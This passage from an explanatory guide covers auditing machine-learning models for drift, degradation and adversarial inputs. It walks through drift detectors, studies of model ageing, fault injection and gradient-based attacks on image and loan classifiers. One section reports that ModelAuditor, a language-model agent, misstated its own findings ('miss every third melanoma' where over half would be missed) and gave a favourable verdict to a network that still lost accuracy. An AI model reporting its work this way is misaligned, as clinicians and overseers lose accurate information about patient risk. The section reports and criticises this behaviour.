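| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier two-sample test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing each feature separately, even with a strict correction for multiple testing, performed about as well as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Even the best method missed a fifth of the changes with 10,000 cases, and nearly half of the small ones. Their experiments used images classified by neural networks, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a table of loan applications.

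Singh compared five methods on tabular data by gradually raising the ages in a census dataset. The KS test detected the drift on up to 90% of days, compared with at most 46% for a classifier test, while MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing. But he changed only one feature, which favoured the KS test because it examines features one at a time. His tables also show identical counts with and without correction for multiple tests, although he concludes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms.

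Pullu and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They inserted artificial drift into a table of 137.5 million rows and used an approximation of MMD whose computation grows in proportion to the number of rows. This method detected strong drift 80.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Single-feature KS tests raised an alarm every time, with or without drift, because some columns resembled ID numbers and because of how the researchers had sampled the data. The MMD method was unreliable when the drift altered fewer than 0.6% of the outcomes.

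This does not show that MMD is better at finding changes in how features combine, because the drift also changed the overall distribution of an artificial outcome column. A single-feature test could have detected that change in a better-designed sample. For the loan audit, an auditor could reasonably run single-feature tests that exclude the identifier columns, a KS test on the model's predictions, and one test of whole cases.

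### Detecting drift case by case

A scheduled audit compares two fixed sets of cases. An organisation that wants an alarm soon after something changes can use a stream detector, which processes cases one at a time. Most stream detectors monitor the model's errors, recording 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, so outcomes must arrive quickly. These detectors would suit a model that detects card fraud better than one that predicts defaults several years away.

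Suppose a fraud model's error rate rises from 0.18 to 0.30. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, works as follows:

1. After case i, calculate the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard error, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i).
2. Keep the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min.
3. Give a warning if pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, and start saving cases.
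4. Declare drift if pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 3 × s_min. Then reset the detector and, if desired, retrain the model on the saved cases.

Suppose a model's error rate has been 0.18 for 500 cases and then rises to 0.30. The threshold for drift under the Drift Detection Method (DDM) is 0.18 + 3 × 0.017, or about 0.23, and DDM needs roughly 220 more cases to detect the rise. After 5,000 stable cases it would need about 500, because the old cases dilute the new errors.

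The Page-Hinkley test, based on work by the statistician Ewan Page in 1954, adds up departures from the average:

1. Update the average of all values so far, x̄ₜ.
2. Add xₜ − x̄ₜ − δ to a running total. The tolerance δ stops small fluctuations from accumulating.
3. Keep the lowest value that the total has reached.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest value by more than a threshold, λ.

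With δ = 0.05 and a long stable history, each case after the change adds about 0.30 − 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.07 to the total. If λ is 10, the alarm comes after about 140 cases. A lower λ would bring it sooner but cause more false alarms.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a window of recent values whose length varies. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007.

1. Add the newest value to the window.
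2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, and compare their averages. Repeat this for other splits.
3. If any difference exceeds a limit ε, report a change and discard the oldest values.
4. Otherwise, keep the whole window and let it grow.

In its basic form, the limit is

ε = √(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4(n₀ + n₁) / α))

where α controls the rate of false alarms. With 1,000 values in each part and α = 0.002, ε is 0.123, so the basic version would narrowly miss a rise of 0.12. Common implementations use a less cautious limit that takes the variance of the data into account.

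*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compares ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley with eleven other drift detectors. The researchers inserted four kinds of drift into seven real datasets, ran 50 trials for each combination, and tuned every detector on datasets other than the one they tested it on. SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with earlier ones, were the most consistent. ADWIN did well on some kinds of drift, DDM performed moderately, and Page-Hinkley was among the worst even after tuning.

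The comparison also included a detector that examined only the inputs. It ranked first when the researchers abruptly shuffled the order of the features, but near the bottom when they changed the correct labels and left the inputs alone.

Page-Hinkley did better in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), which compared ten detectors on 16 datasets. No detector was best on every measure. Page-Hinkley was slow but gave few false alarms, as did DDM, while ADWIN found the most drifts but gave more false alarms. The benchmark used default settings and a score that combines detection, false alarms and delay, which may explain part of the disagreement.

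Results also depend on the model whose errors the detector monitors. In one of Iovine and colleagues' tests, DDM scored best of three detectors when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, and worst when it monitored a kind of decision tree on the same data. An auditor therefore can't assume that the best detector in a published benchmark will work best for the model under audit. They can instead insert artificial drift into the model's past data and measure how often and how quickly each detector finds it.

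Both comparisons assume that outcomes arrive immediately. Cerqueira and colleagues also shuffled their data to remove any existing drift, which removed seasonal patterns that could cause false alarms in practice.

### Testing whether new data are worse

Drift can be real but harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had generally treated as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on them gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not noticeably harm the classifier, so retraining it would have wasted effort.

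Rabanser and colleagues suggest separating harmful from harmless drift by finding the new cases that a classifier can most confidently tell apart from the old ones, getting their correct labels and checking the model's accuracy on them. The loan auditor would have to wait years for those labels.

In *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, Kamulete (2022) proposes a test that can work without new labels. It tests whether the new data are substantively worse than the reference data, not just whether the two differ. The user first chooses an outlier score, for which higher values mean "worse". For the loan model, this could be how close each predicted probability is to 0.5, since the model is least certain about applicants whose probabilities are near 0.5.

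The test then compares the scores in the two sets. For any threshold, let u be the share of reference cases above it and v the share of current cases above it. Plotting v against u for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random current case scores higher than a random reference case. The AUC is 0.5 if the scores have the same distribution in both sets.

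An ordinary AUC gives equal weight to changes among typical and extreme cases. Kamulete's weighted AUC gives more weight to high thresholds, which only the worst cases exceed. According to the manual for his R package dsos, *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the weighted AUC is 1/12 in large samples when nothing has changed. A weight of (1 − u)² produces this value:

∫₀¹ u(1 − u)² du = 1/12

This weight is 0.81 for a threshold that 10% of reference cases exceed and only 0.01 for one that 90% exceed. If 20% of current applicants exceed the first threshold, the weighted AUC rises noticeably.

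The auditor obtains a p-value by shuffling the "reference" and "current" labels, as with MMD, or from a faster approximation for large samples. The scoring model must not have trained on any of the cases it scores in either set. Otherwise the reference cases look less unusual than they are, and the test is invalid.

The result depends heavily on the choice of score. In one demonstration, a random split of iris measurements gave a p-value of about 0.004 when the score was how easily a classifier could tell which flowers were new, but scores based on prediction errors and uncertainty showed no sign of harm. When the new set contained only flowers from the most typical part of the data, a score for unusualness showed no sign of harm, but the scores for errors and uncertainty did, because two species overlap there.

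A large sample can make a trivial worsening statistically significant. The package's Bayesian version partly addresses this by estimating the probability that the weighted AUC exceeds a threshold. The auditor can set that threshold above 1/12 but would also have to justify it.

A good result also doesn't rule out concept shift, because the loan model's predictions and any score based on their uncertainty depend only on the application forms.

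## Has the model got worse, and what would make it worse?

A drift test can show that the loan model's applicants have changed, but the auditor needs outcomes to measure whether the model now makes more mistakes. Without them, the auditor can estimate the model's accuracy under stated assumptions. The auditor can also damage the data on purpose to learn which faults would harm the model.

### Testing by time period

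To measure degradation, an auditor scores the model on cases that came after its training data, one period at a time. Splitting the cases by time rather than at random can change the score a lot. *SEROA* (2026) tested three neural networks that identify which kind of online service produced a stream of encrypted traffic. It scored them on macro-F1, the average across all classes of F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. All three scored above 90% with a random split, but only about 75% when trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic.

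Cases near the dividing date can still leak information, for instance if the same customer appears on both sides. For this reason, *Beyond Churn* (2026), a project on retail bank customers, left a three-month gap between the training period and the test cases.

Comparing only finished loans from different years would also be misleading, because short loans finish first. It is fairer to compare all loans over the same length of time, for example by counting defaults within the first 12 months.

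Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested credit-risk models on a dataset of 1.35 million loans. They trained one model on loans issued before 2010 and scored it, unchanged, on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They compared it with a model retrained every year, and with a policy of intervening only when drift and poor scores crossed thresholds. A selective policy cost about 73% less than annual retraining, with a modest loss in ranking quality, but the saving depends on their assumption that retraining costs five times as much as adjusting the probabilities. They also chose the thresholds using the same nine years on which they scored the policy, whereas a bank would have to choose them in advance.

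### Four scores that can change separately

Accuracy depends on the decision cut-off and can hide other changes in a model. An auditor should also track the model's ranking quality, calibration and accuracy on the worst subgroup.

The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted probability of default than a randomly chosen borrower who repays.

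A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 30% of the applicants with a predicted probability of 0.3 go on to default. One measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups the predictions into bands:

ECE = Σ (cases in band / all cases) × |share who defaulted − average prediction|

Another method fits a line to the log-odds, with p the predicted probability and q the actual one:

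ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept, a, of 0 and a slope, b, of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, applicants with a prediction of 0.9 default 82% of the time, and those with a prediction of 0.1 default 18% of the time.

Calibration can fail while the ranking stays the same. In the earlier example of label shift, the recession doubles the share of defaulters from 10% to 20%. The AUC does not change, but the odds of default rise by a factor of (0.2 / 0.8) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 2.25 for every applicant. If the model was calibrated before the recession, applicants with a predicted risk of 0.4 now default 60% of the time, and the bank still approves them.

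An average can also hide a group for which the model is much less accurate. The loan model was right about 410 of the 500 applicants with known outcomes. Suppose 50 of them are recent graduates, and the model was right about 32 of those (0.64) and 378 of the other 450 (0.84). The graduates' 95% interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.77, so the model is probably less accurate for them, but the auditor can't say by how much. The auditor also has to choose the groups when planning the audit, because a group can score badly by chance. If the auditor divided the 500 applicants into 20 groups of 25 and the model were equally accurate on all of them, the worst group would typically still score about 0.68.

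### How models have aged in practice

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure ageing systematically. They combined four kinds of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations they simulated thousands of deployments, training a model on one year of data and testing it after a random delay. They then compared the errors:

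relative error = mean squared error after the delay / mean squared error at deployment

Performance degraded in 91% of the combinations tested. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In some, the typical error stayed low but the largest errors grew. On one weather dataset, a neural network deteriorated after a year, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate.

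Vela and colleagues conclude that drift can trigger ageing but can't fully explain it. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that models age. They excluded datasets in which the target changed abruptly, but how the target depends on the inputs could still have changed slowly and harmed one kind of model more than another. Their models also predicted quantities such as temperature, so the 91% is not an estimate of how often classifiers like the loan model degrade.

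*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four hospital AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their cut-offs. Each cell below gives the score before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration of inpatients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
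| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: patient outcomes from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened in the first six months, when the fall in AUC was still small enough to be due to chance. System D does not show calibration worsening first, because both of its early changes were within the margin of error.

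Calibration worsened in all four systems as more of the expected inputs went missing, but the decline had little association with changes in patient demographics. Hospital staff could have counted missing inputs immediately, while confirmed diagnoses for system C took two to eight weeks. Missing data is therefore a useful early warning, though the study can't establish that it caused the decline. The four systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the results.

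*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, a smaller study, reports a similar pattern. Its model had an AUC of 0.88 on 152 later patients but a calibration slope of only 0.58. These patients did not differ significantly from the original 928 in the model's inputs or in the proportion who became thirsty, although a sample of 152 is too small to rule out moderate drift.

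Ranking quality can also collapse, or last for years. For *AI Gone Astray* (2022), researchers trained models on public hospital data to imitate commercial sepsis predictors. One model, which used the same features as a product from the software company Epic, fell from an AUC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. The Hong Kong models in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* kept their ranking quality. A model trained on 2008 patients had an AUC of 0.85 on 2018 patients, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 patients.

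A model's score can fall because the model is out of date or because later data is harder to classify, for instance because the classes have come to overlap. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual comparison of early and late scores can't separate these explanations. An auditor can investigate by training a new model on recent data and testing both models on the same cases. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the F1 score of an unchanged fraud detector fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. The score of the best retrained version fell by about as much, from 0.30 to 0.22. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from harder data, including a lower rate of fraud, and retraining would not have prevented it.

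### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

The loan auditor has no outcomes for 9,500 of the current applicants. Confidence-based performance estimation fills the gap with the model's own probabilities. If those are right, a prediction of "default" at 0.9 has a 90% chance of being correct, and a prediction of "repay" at 0.3 has a 70% chance. With a cut-off of 0.5,

estimated accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

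The table applies this to four applicants, before and after a hypothetical change in which the true risks of the last two rise but their application forms stay the same.

| Predicted risk | Prediction | Estimated chance it is correct | New true risk | True chance it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Default | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | Default | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | Repay | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
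| 0.1 | Repay | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Average** | | **0.825** | | **0.725** |

The expected accuracy has fallen ten percentage points, from above the bank's minimum of 0.80 to below it. The estimate is still 0.825 because the model receives the same forms and returns the same probabilities.

Average thresholded confidence, which Saurabh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not need the probabilities to be calibrated. The auditor sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference cases above it equals the model's known accuracy on those cases. If the model was right about 84% of the reference cases, 84% of them exceed the threshold. The estimated accuracy on the current data is the share of current cases above the same threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, three of the four applicants in the table are above it, so the estimated accuracy is 0.75. This estimate, too, is the same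 before and after the change in risk.

Both methods can work under covariate shift. If an advertising campaign attracts more applicants with predicted risks near 0.5, both estimates will fall, as they should. But the probabilities have to be right for each kind of applicant, not just on average. Suppose half of the reference applicants with a predicted risk of 0.3 were graduates with a true risk of 0.4, and the other half had a true risk of 0.2, so the prediction was right on average. If graduates come to make up three-quarters of this group, its true risk rises to 0.35, although nobody's own risk has changed.

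Under concept shift, these methods fail for the same reason as drift tests on the application forms, and no refinement can fix them without new outcomes. The loan auditor can, however, check the method on the 500 applicants with known outcomes. If it estimates an accuracy of 0.87 for them and the model's actual accuracy is 0.82, the auditor has reason to distrust the method's estimate for the other 9,500. Such an estimate can't support the claim by itself, though it can justify collecting outcomes sooner.

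### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

The same change in the data can come from a change in people's behaviour or from a fault in the software that records it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may be losing interest, and more of them will then leave. Or the software may have failed to match some subscribers to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

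Existing methods of estimating performance assume one of these causes. Importance weighting gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones, as if the population had changed. Optimal transport pairs current records with past cases and carries over the past outcomes, as if only the recording had changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured the average error in the estimated F1 score:

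| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption holds. When both things changed, each did worse than assuming that nothing had.

Counterfactual model testing reproduces both changes on old cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose the bank's payroll feed has failed for 30% of the 2026 applications, and its software fills each gap with the average income. Over the same period, online applications have risen from 40% to 60% of the total. The auditor would proceed as follows:

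1. Use the feed's logs to find out how often it failed.
2. Delete the income from 30% of the reference cases and fill the gaps in the same way. If the feed failed mainly for small employers, the deletions should follow that pattern.
3. Weight the reference cases to match the current population, using only features that the fault did not affect. Each online application counts as 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 cases and each branch application as 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67.
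4. Run the fixed model on the altered cases and calculate its weighted accuracy.

If accuracy is 0.75 for online applications and 0.85 for branch applications, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.79. The auditor can then repeat the test without deleting any incomes. If this gives 0.83, repairing the feed should raise accuracy by about four percentage points.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2018, by adding faults to later data and comparing the estimates with the true scores. These are the average errors in estimated accuracy for the loans, in percentage points:

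| Fault | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Reproducing both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.46 |
| Changed categories, scales or limits | 8.63 | 2.80 | 2.05 | 1.44 |

The new method's advantage over the older methods is small for missing values and depends on the metric. For the F1 score of the loan models with missing values, assuming no change had an average error of 2.90 points, compared with 3.39 for the new method.

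The method can also help engineers decide what to repair. In a simulated 12-week case at the music service, a failure that removed subscribers' profile data from many records had little effect on the model, while a change in how the software coded payment methods did more harm. In a later week, updating old listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

In the main experiments, the researchers added the faults themselves, so they knew which were present. Estimates became less accurate when some faults went unidentified. The method also assumes that, once the auditor has matched the populations, the old relation between features and outcomes still holds. In the eighth week of the simulation, the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled and the model's performance dropped sharply, but the test did not detect the drop. The loan auditor could use the method to measure the damage from a broken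 feed, but would still need outcomes to detect a change in how people repay.

### Adding faults on purpose

An auditor can also test the model against faults that have not happened yet. The plan has to specify the type and size of each fault and give a reason to think it could occur.

Noise is a small random error in an input. The loan model's weight on income is −0.04 per thousand dollars, so an error of $5,000 changes *z* by 0.2. If reported incomes have random errors with a standard deviation of $5,000, an applicant with a predicted risk of 0.45 will cross the cut-off about 16% of the time, while one with a predicted risk of 0.1 almost never will. The auditor adds noise to the inputs, repeats this with several random seeds, and reports the accuracy and the share of predictions that change.

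The effect of missing values depends on whose values are missing. Suppose an applicant who earns $20,000 would have a predicted risk of 0.6, but he leaves out his income and the bank's software fills in the average of $60,000. This lowers *z* by 1.6 and his predicted risk to 0.23, so the bank approves him. If incomes go missing at random, these errors will raise some predicted risks and lower others, but if mainly poor applicants leave out their incomes, nearly all the errors will make applicants look safer.

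Extrapolation means making predictions for cases outside the range of the training data. If the highest income in training was $200,000, the training data contain no evidence about an applicant who earns $500,000. The model's formula still subtracts 20 from *z*, which makes the predicted risk almost zero however much the applicant owes. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can't predict a share price above the highest one in its training data. This limit may explain some of the ageing that Vela and colleagues found. The auditor can count the current cases outside the training range and score them separately.

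For images, auditors apply corruptions such as blur, noise and fog at increasing levels of severity. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the best-known benchmark of this kind, ImageNet-C, in 2019. It has 15 corruptions at five levels each. For each corruption, auditors add up the model's error rates at the five levels and divide the total by the total for AlexNet, an older network. The main score is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions.

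An average can mislead an auditor who has a particular use in mind. If a model's error rates at the five levels are 10%, 12%, 15%, 30% and 60%, the average is about 25%. A clinic whose photographs never get worse than level 2 should expect about 11%, while a clinic with very poor cameras might see 60%. The auditor should report the error at each level and find out which levels occur in practice.

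### Searching for the most damaging errors

Random faults may be much less harmful than the errors that real organisations make. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined 398 public census tables and found that, for 91% of the columns with gaps, other columns predicted which values were missing with an F1 score above 0.9. They then built SAVAGE, a program that searches for the realistic pattern of errors that does the most damage.

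The user chooses a type of error, such as missing values or wrong labels, and a limit on how many rows it may affect. SAVAGE then works as follows:

1. Try rules that use one feature to select the rows to corrupt, such as occupation.
2. For each rule, tune the details, such as which occupations to select and how likely an error is. An optimiser uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.
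3. In every trial, train the model again on the corrupted data and score it on a separate test set.
4. Keep the most damaging rules, add another feature to each, and repeat until the damage stops increasing or the rules reach a maximum length.

On census data about incomes, Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE with the worst of 100 random corruptions. The table gives the AUC of a logistic regression after an automatic cleaning program had tried to repair the missing values:

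| Limit on corrupted rows | Worst of 100 random corruptions | SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 |

SAVAGE also found more damaging error patterns than human experts had. On a dataset about diabetes, a model trained on clean data had an F1 score of 0.95. With errors in up to 30% of the rows, an earlier benchmark's hand-written pattern lowered the score to 0.87, while SAVAGE's pattern lowered it to 0.36. When errors were limited to 10% of the rows, SAVAGE found a pattern in which values were missing for diabetic patients who had no family history of the disease and had been pregnant at most twice.

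Errors that depend on the outcome can occur in training data, for instance if a bank deletes the files of borrowers who defaulted. They are harder to imagine in new loan applications, because nobody yet knows who will default. Users can exclude error patterns they consider unrealistic, so the results depend partly on their judgement.

By default, SAVAGE corrupts the training data and trains a new model each time. It therefore tests whether the bank's way of building models can withstand bad data, not whether the fixed 2024 model is accurate on current applicants. To test that, the auditor would have to adapt the search to corrupt the test cases and leave the model unchanged. The search also picks whichever pattern does the most harm on one test set, so the auditor should measure the damage again on cases the search has not used.

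### An agent that plans and reports its own audit

Choosing realistic faults takes expertise, and one project has given the task to a language model. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, an agent that tests medical image classifiers and runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The user tells the agent how a clinic will use the classifier. Two copies of the language model then debate which metrics to use and which of 22 image changes to apply, and at what strengths. Ordinary code runs the tests, by default on a tenth of the data, and the agent writes a report with advice on retraining. An audit takes about ten minutes and costs around $0.50.

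In one test, the user told the agent that rural clinics would use a melanoma classifier with smartphone cameras. The agent chose to vary the lighting and zoom, among other things. Modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity, the share of melanomas it detects, from 0.59 to 0.47. Kuhn and Buettner then tested the classifier on photographs from other hospitals, with uneven lighting and lesions away from the centre, and its AUC fell by over 15%. This fits the agent's diagnosis of the classifier, although the two sets of photographs differed in other ways.

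The agent's report contains a serious error. It warns that under typical clinic lighting the model would "miss every third melanoma", but a sensitivity of 0.47 means it would miss more than half. Even under the original lighting it would miss 41%. The paper repeats the mistake in its own text.

Kuhn and Buettner also retrained several networks on images altered as the agent advised. They say this recovered 15–25% of the performance lost in new settings. Going by their figures for cancer detection in tissue slides, the recovery was larger, at 29–70%, depending on the network, when measured by balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on healthy and cancerous tissue). On chest X-rays, however, the advised alterations were barely better than a standard set. For one network the AUCs were 78.93% and 78.84%, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

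One of the retrained networks had a balanced accuracy of 98% on slides from familiar hospitals and 88% on slides from a new one. A fresh copy of the agent audited this network and concluded that it could "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". The agent had no acceptance criterion to apply, so it gave a favourable report on a network that still lost ten percentage points at a new hospital. An auditor who uses such an agent should set the criterion beforehand, have code insert the numbers into the report, and check every sentence that interprets them.

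## How are adversarial inputs found, and what do the scores mean?

SAVAGE looks for one pattern of errors that harms a model across many cases, while an adversarial attack looks for a separate change to each input. The methods below apply to classifiers of tables and images. Attacks on language models change text and need other techniques.

### An attack as an optimisation problem

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. For a classifier it is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.05 if p is 0.95, and 3.0 if p is 0.05. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

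maximise L(x + δ, y) over every δ in S

Here x is the input, y the correct class, δ the change and S the set of changes that the threat model allows.

For images, S usually limits how much each colour value can change. Researchers call this limit an L∞ ("L-infinity") budget and write its size as ε. If colours are on a scale from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. An L2 budget instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

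For the loan model, an auditor can solve the problem by hand. Suppose a simplified version has three features, each measured in standard deviations from its average. An applicant has z = 0.6, which corresponds to a default probability of 0.65, so the model predicts default. To change the prediction, he needs to bring z below 0 without changing any feature by more than the budget of 0.2.

| Feature | Weight | Best change for him | Effect on z |
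|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments on credit record | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Income | −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Monthly rent | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Together these changes lower z by 0.7, to −0.1, and the model now predicts that he will repay. For any linear model, the largest possible shift in z is ε × Σ|wᵢ|, which here is 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7.

But the credit bureau supplies the number of missed payments, so he probably can't alter it. If he can change only his income and rent, he can lower z by at most 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, and the model still predicts default. The two calculations differ only in what they assume he can change, so an auditor who reports a successful attack also has to report the threat model.

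### Attacks that follow the gradient

With white-box access, an auditor can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which to move each value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

1. Run the model on the input and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each input value.
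3. Raise each value by ε if its gradient is positive, and lower it by ε if its gradient is negative.

The formula for the altered input is x + ε × sign(∇ₓL). For a logistic regression, this gives exactly the worst change within the budget, and it matches the table above. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. A budget of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

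They also explain why images are easy to attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a linear model gives each one a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel. A model can therefore do well on the noise tests described earlier and still be easy to attack.

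In a neural network, the gradient describes the loss only near the input, so one large step may miss the change that raises the loss most. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) direction than along a random one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard white-box attack:

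1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Take a small step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient.
3. Move any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel started at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, a step to 0.54 becomes 0.53.
4. Compute the gradient again and repeat, often 20 to 100 times.
5. Restart from other random points and keep the input with the highest loss.

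Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, in which a developer attacks each training example and trains the network on the altered version to keep the worst-case loss low.

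### Attacks without the gradient

An auditor with black-box access can search by trial and error. The best-known method for images comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. It lowers the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class:

1. Pick a square patch of the image at random. The patches get smaller as the search goes on.
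2. Move the colours in the patch to the edge of the budget, up or down at random.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
4. Stop when the margin is negative, which means the model has made an error, or when the queries run out.

This search requires the model's scores, so a system that returned only the class name would need a different one. Square patches also make little sense for a table, where the order of the columns is arbitrary, so the auditor would change random groups of features instead. The auditor doesn't need to search for the logistic regression, because a few queries are enough to work out its weights.

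A transfer attack needs even less access. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks the substitute with PGD, and submits the altered inputs to the real model. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues transferred attacks between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the inputs made for the adversarially trained network, which misclassified 19.6% of the inputs made for the ordinary one.

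A direct FGSM attack on the adversarially trained network produced an error rate of only 17.9%, lower than that from a transfer attack, which uses inputs crafted against a different model. An attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one with none, so the direct attack was probably missing some of the worst inputs. Stronger direct attacks do reduce accuracy more than transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 46% under their strongest direct attacks and over 64% under transfer attacks.

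### Attacks on a table of applications

Any combination of pixel values is an image, but many combinations of features could never occur in a loan application, so an auditor attacking the loan model has to build several constraints into S.

One false statement on an application can change several features. Suppose an applicant owes $20,000 and earns $50,000, so his debt-to-income ratio is 0.40. If he claims to earn $55,000, the ratio falls to 0.36. An attack that changed the features separately could raise his income and leave the ratio at 0.40, which is impossible if he still owes $20,000. The auditor should alter the application and let the pipeline's `predict` function compute the features.

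Some values must also be whole numbers or categories. PGD might produce a value of 1.3 dependants, and rounding this to 1 could undo the attack. If the applicant has few options, the auditor can get an exact answer by trying them all. For example, 20 plausible incomes, 5 rents and 4 types of job give only 400 versions of each application.

The auditor also needs to justify the perturbation budget, which limits how much the inputs can change. A change of 0.2 standard deviations might be $5,000 in income and $100 in rent, but a bank that asks for payslips and not for a lease will catch a false income more easily than a false rent. The auditor could set a separate limit for each feature, based on what the bank verifies.

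The attacker's goal determines which errors to look for. An applicant who lies is trying to get a loan, so the auditor has little reason to search for changes that would make a reliable borrower look like a defaulter.

### What the scores count

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can give very different impressions of the same test. Suppose 50 of the 500 applicants with known outcomes defaulted. The model correctly predicted 30 of the defaults, though loan officers approved those applicants anyway, and 380 of the repayments. Its accuracy is 410 out of 500, or 0.82.

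The auditor attacks the 30 applications that the model had correctly flagged and gets 24 of them past the model, so the attack success rate is 24/30, or 80%. Robust accuracy is (410 − 24)/500 = 0.77, a fall of only five percentage points, because most applicants had no reason to attack. A bank that saw only the robust accuracy might not realise that four out of five dishonest applicants could get through.

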